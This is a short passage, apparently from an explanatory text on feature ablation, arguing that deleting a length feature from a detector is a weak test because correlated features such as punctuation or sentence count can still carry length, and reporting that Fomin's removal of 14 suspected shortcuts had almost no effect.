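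Deleting the length feature from the first detector would be a weaker test, because the detector could still recover length from features that track punctuation or the number of sentences. Fomin removed 14 suspected shortcuts with almost no effect, probably because other features carried the same information.
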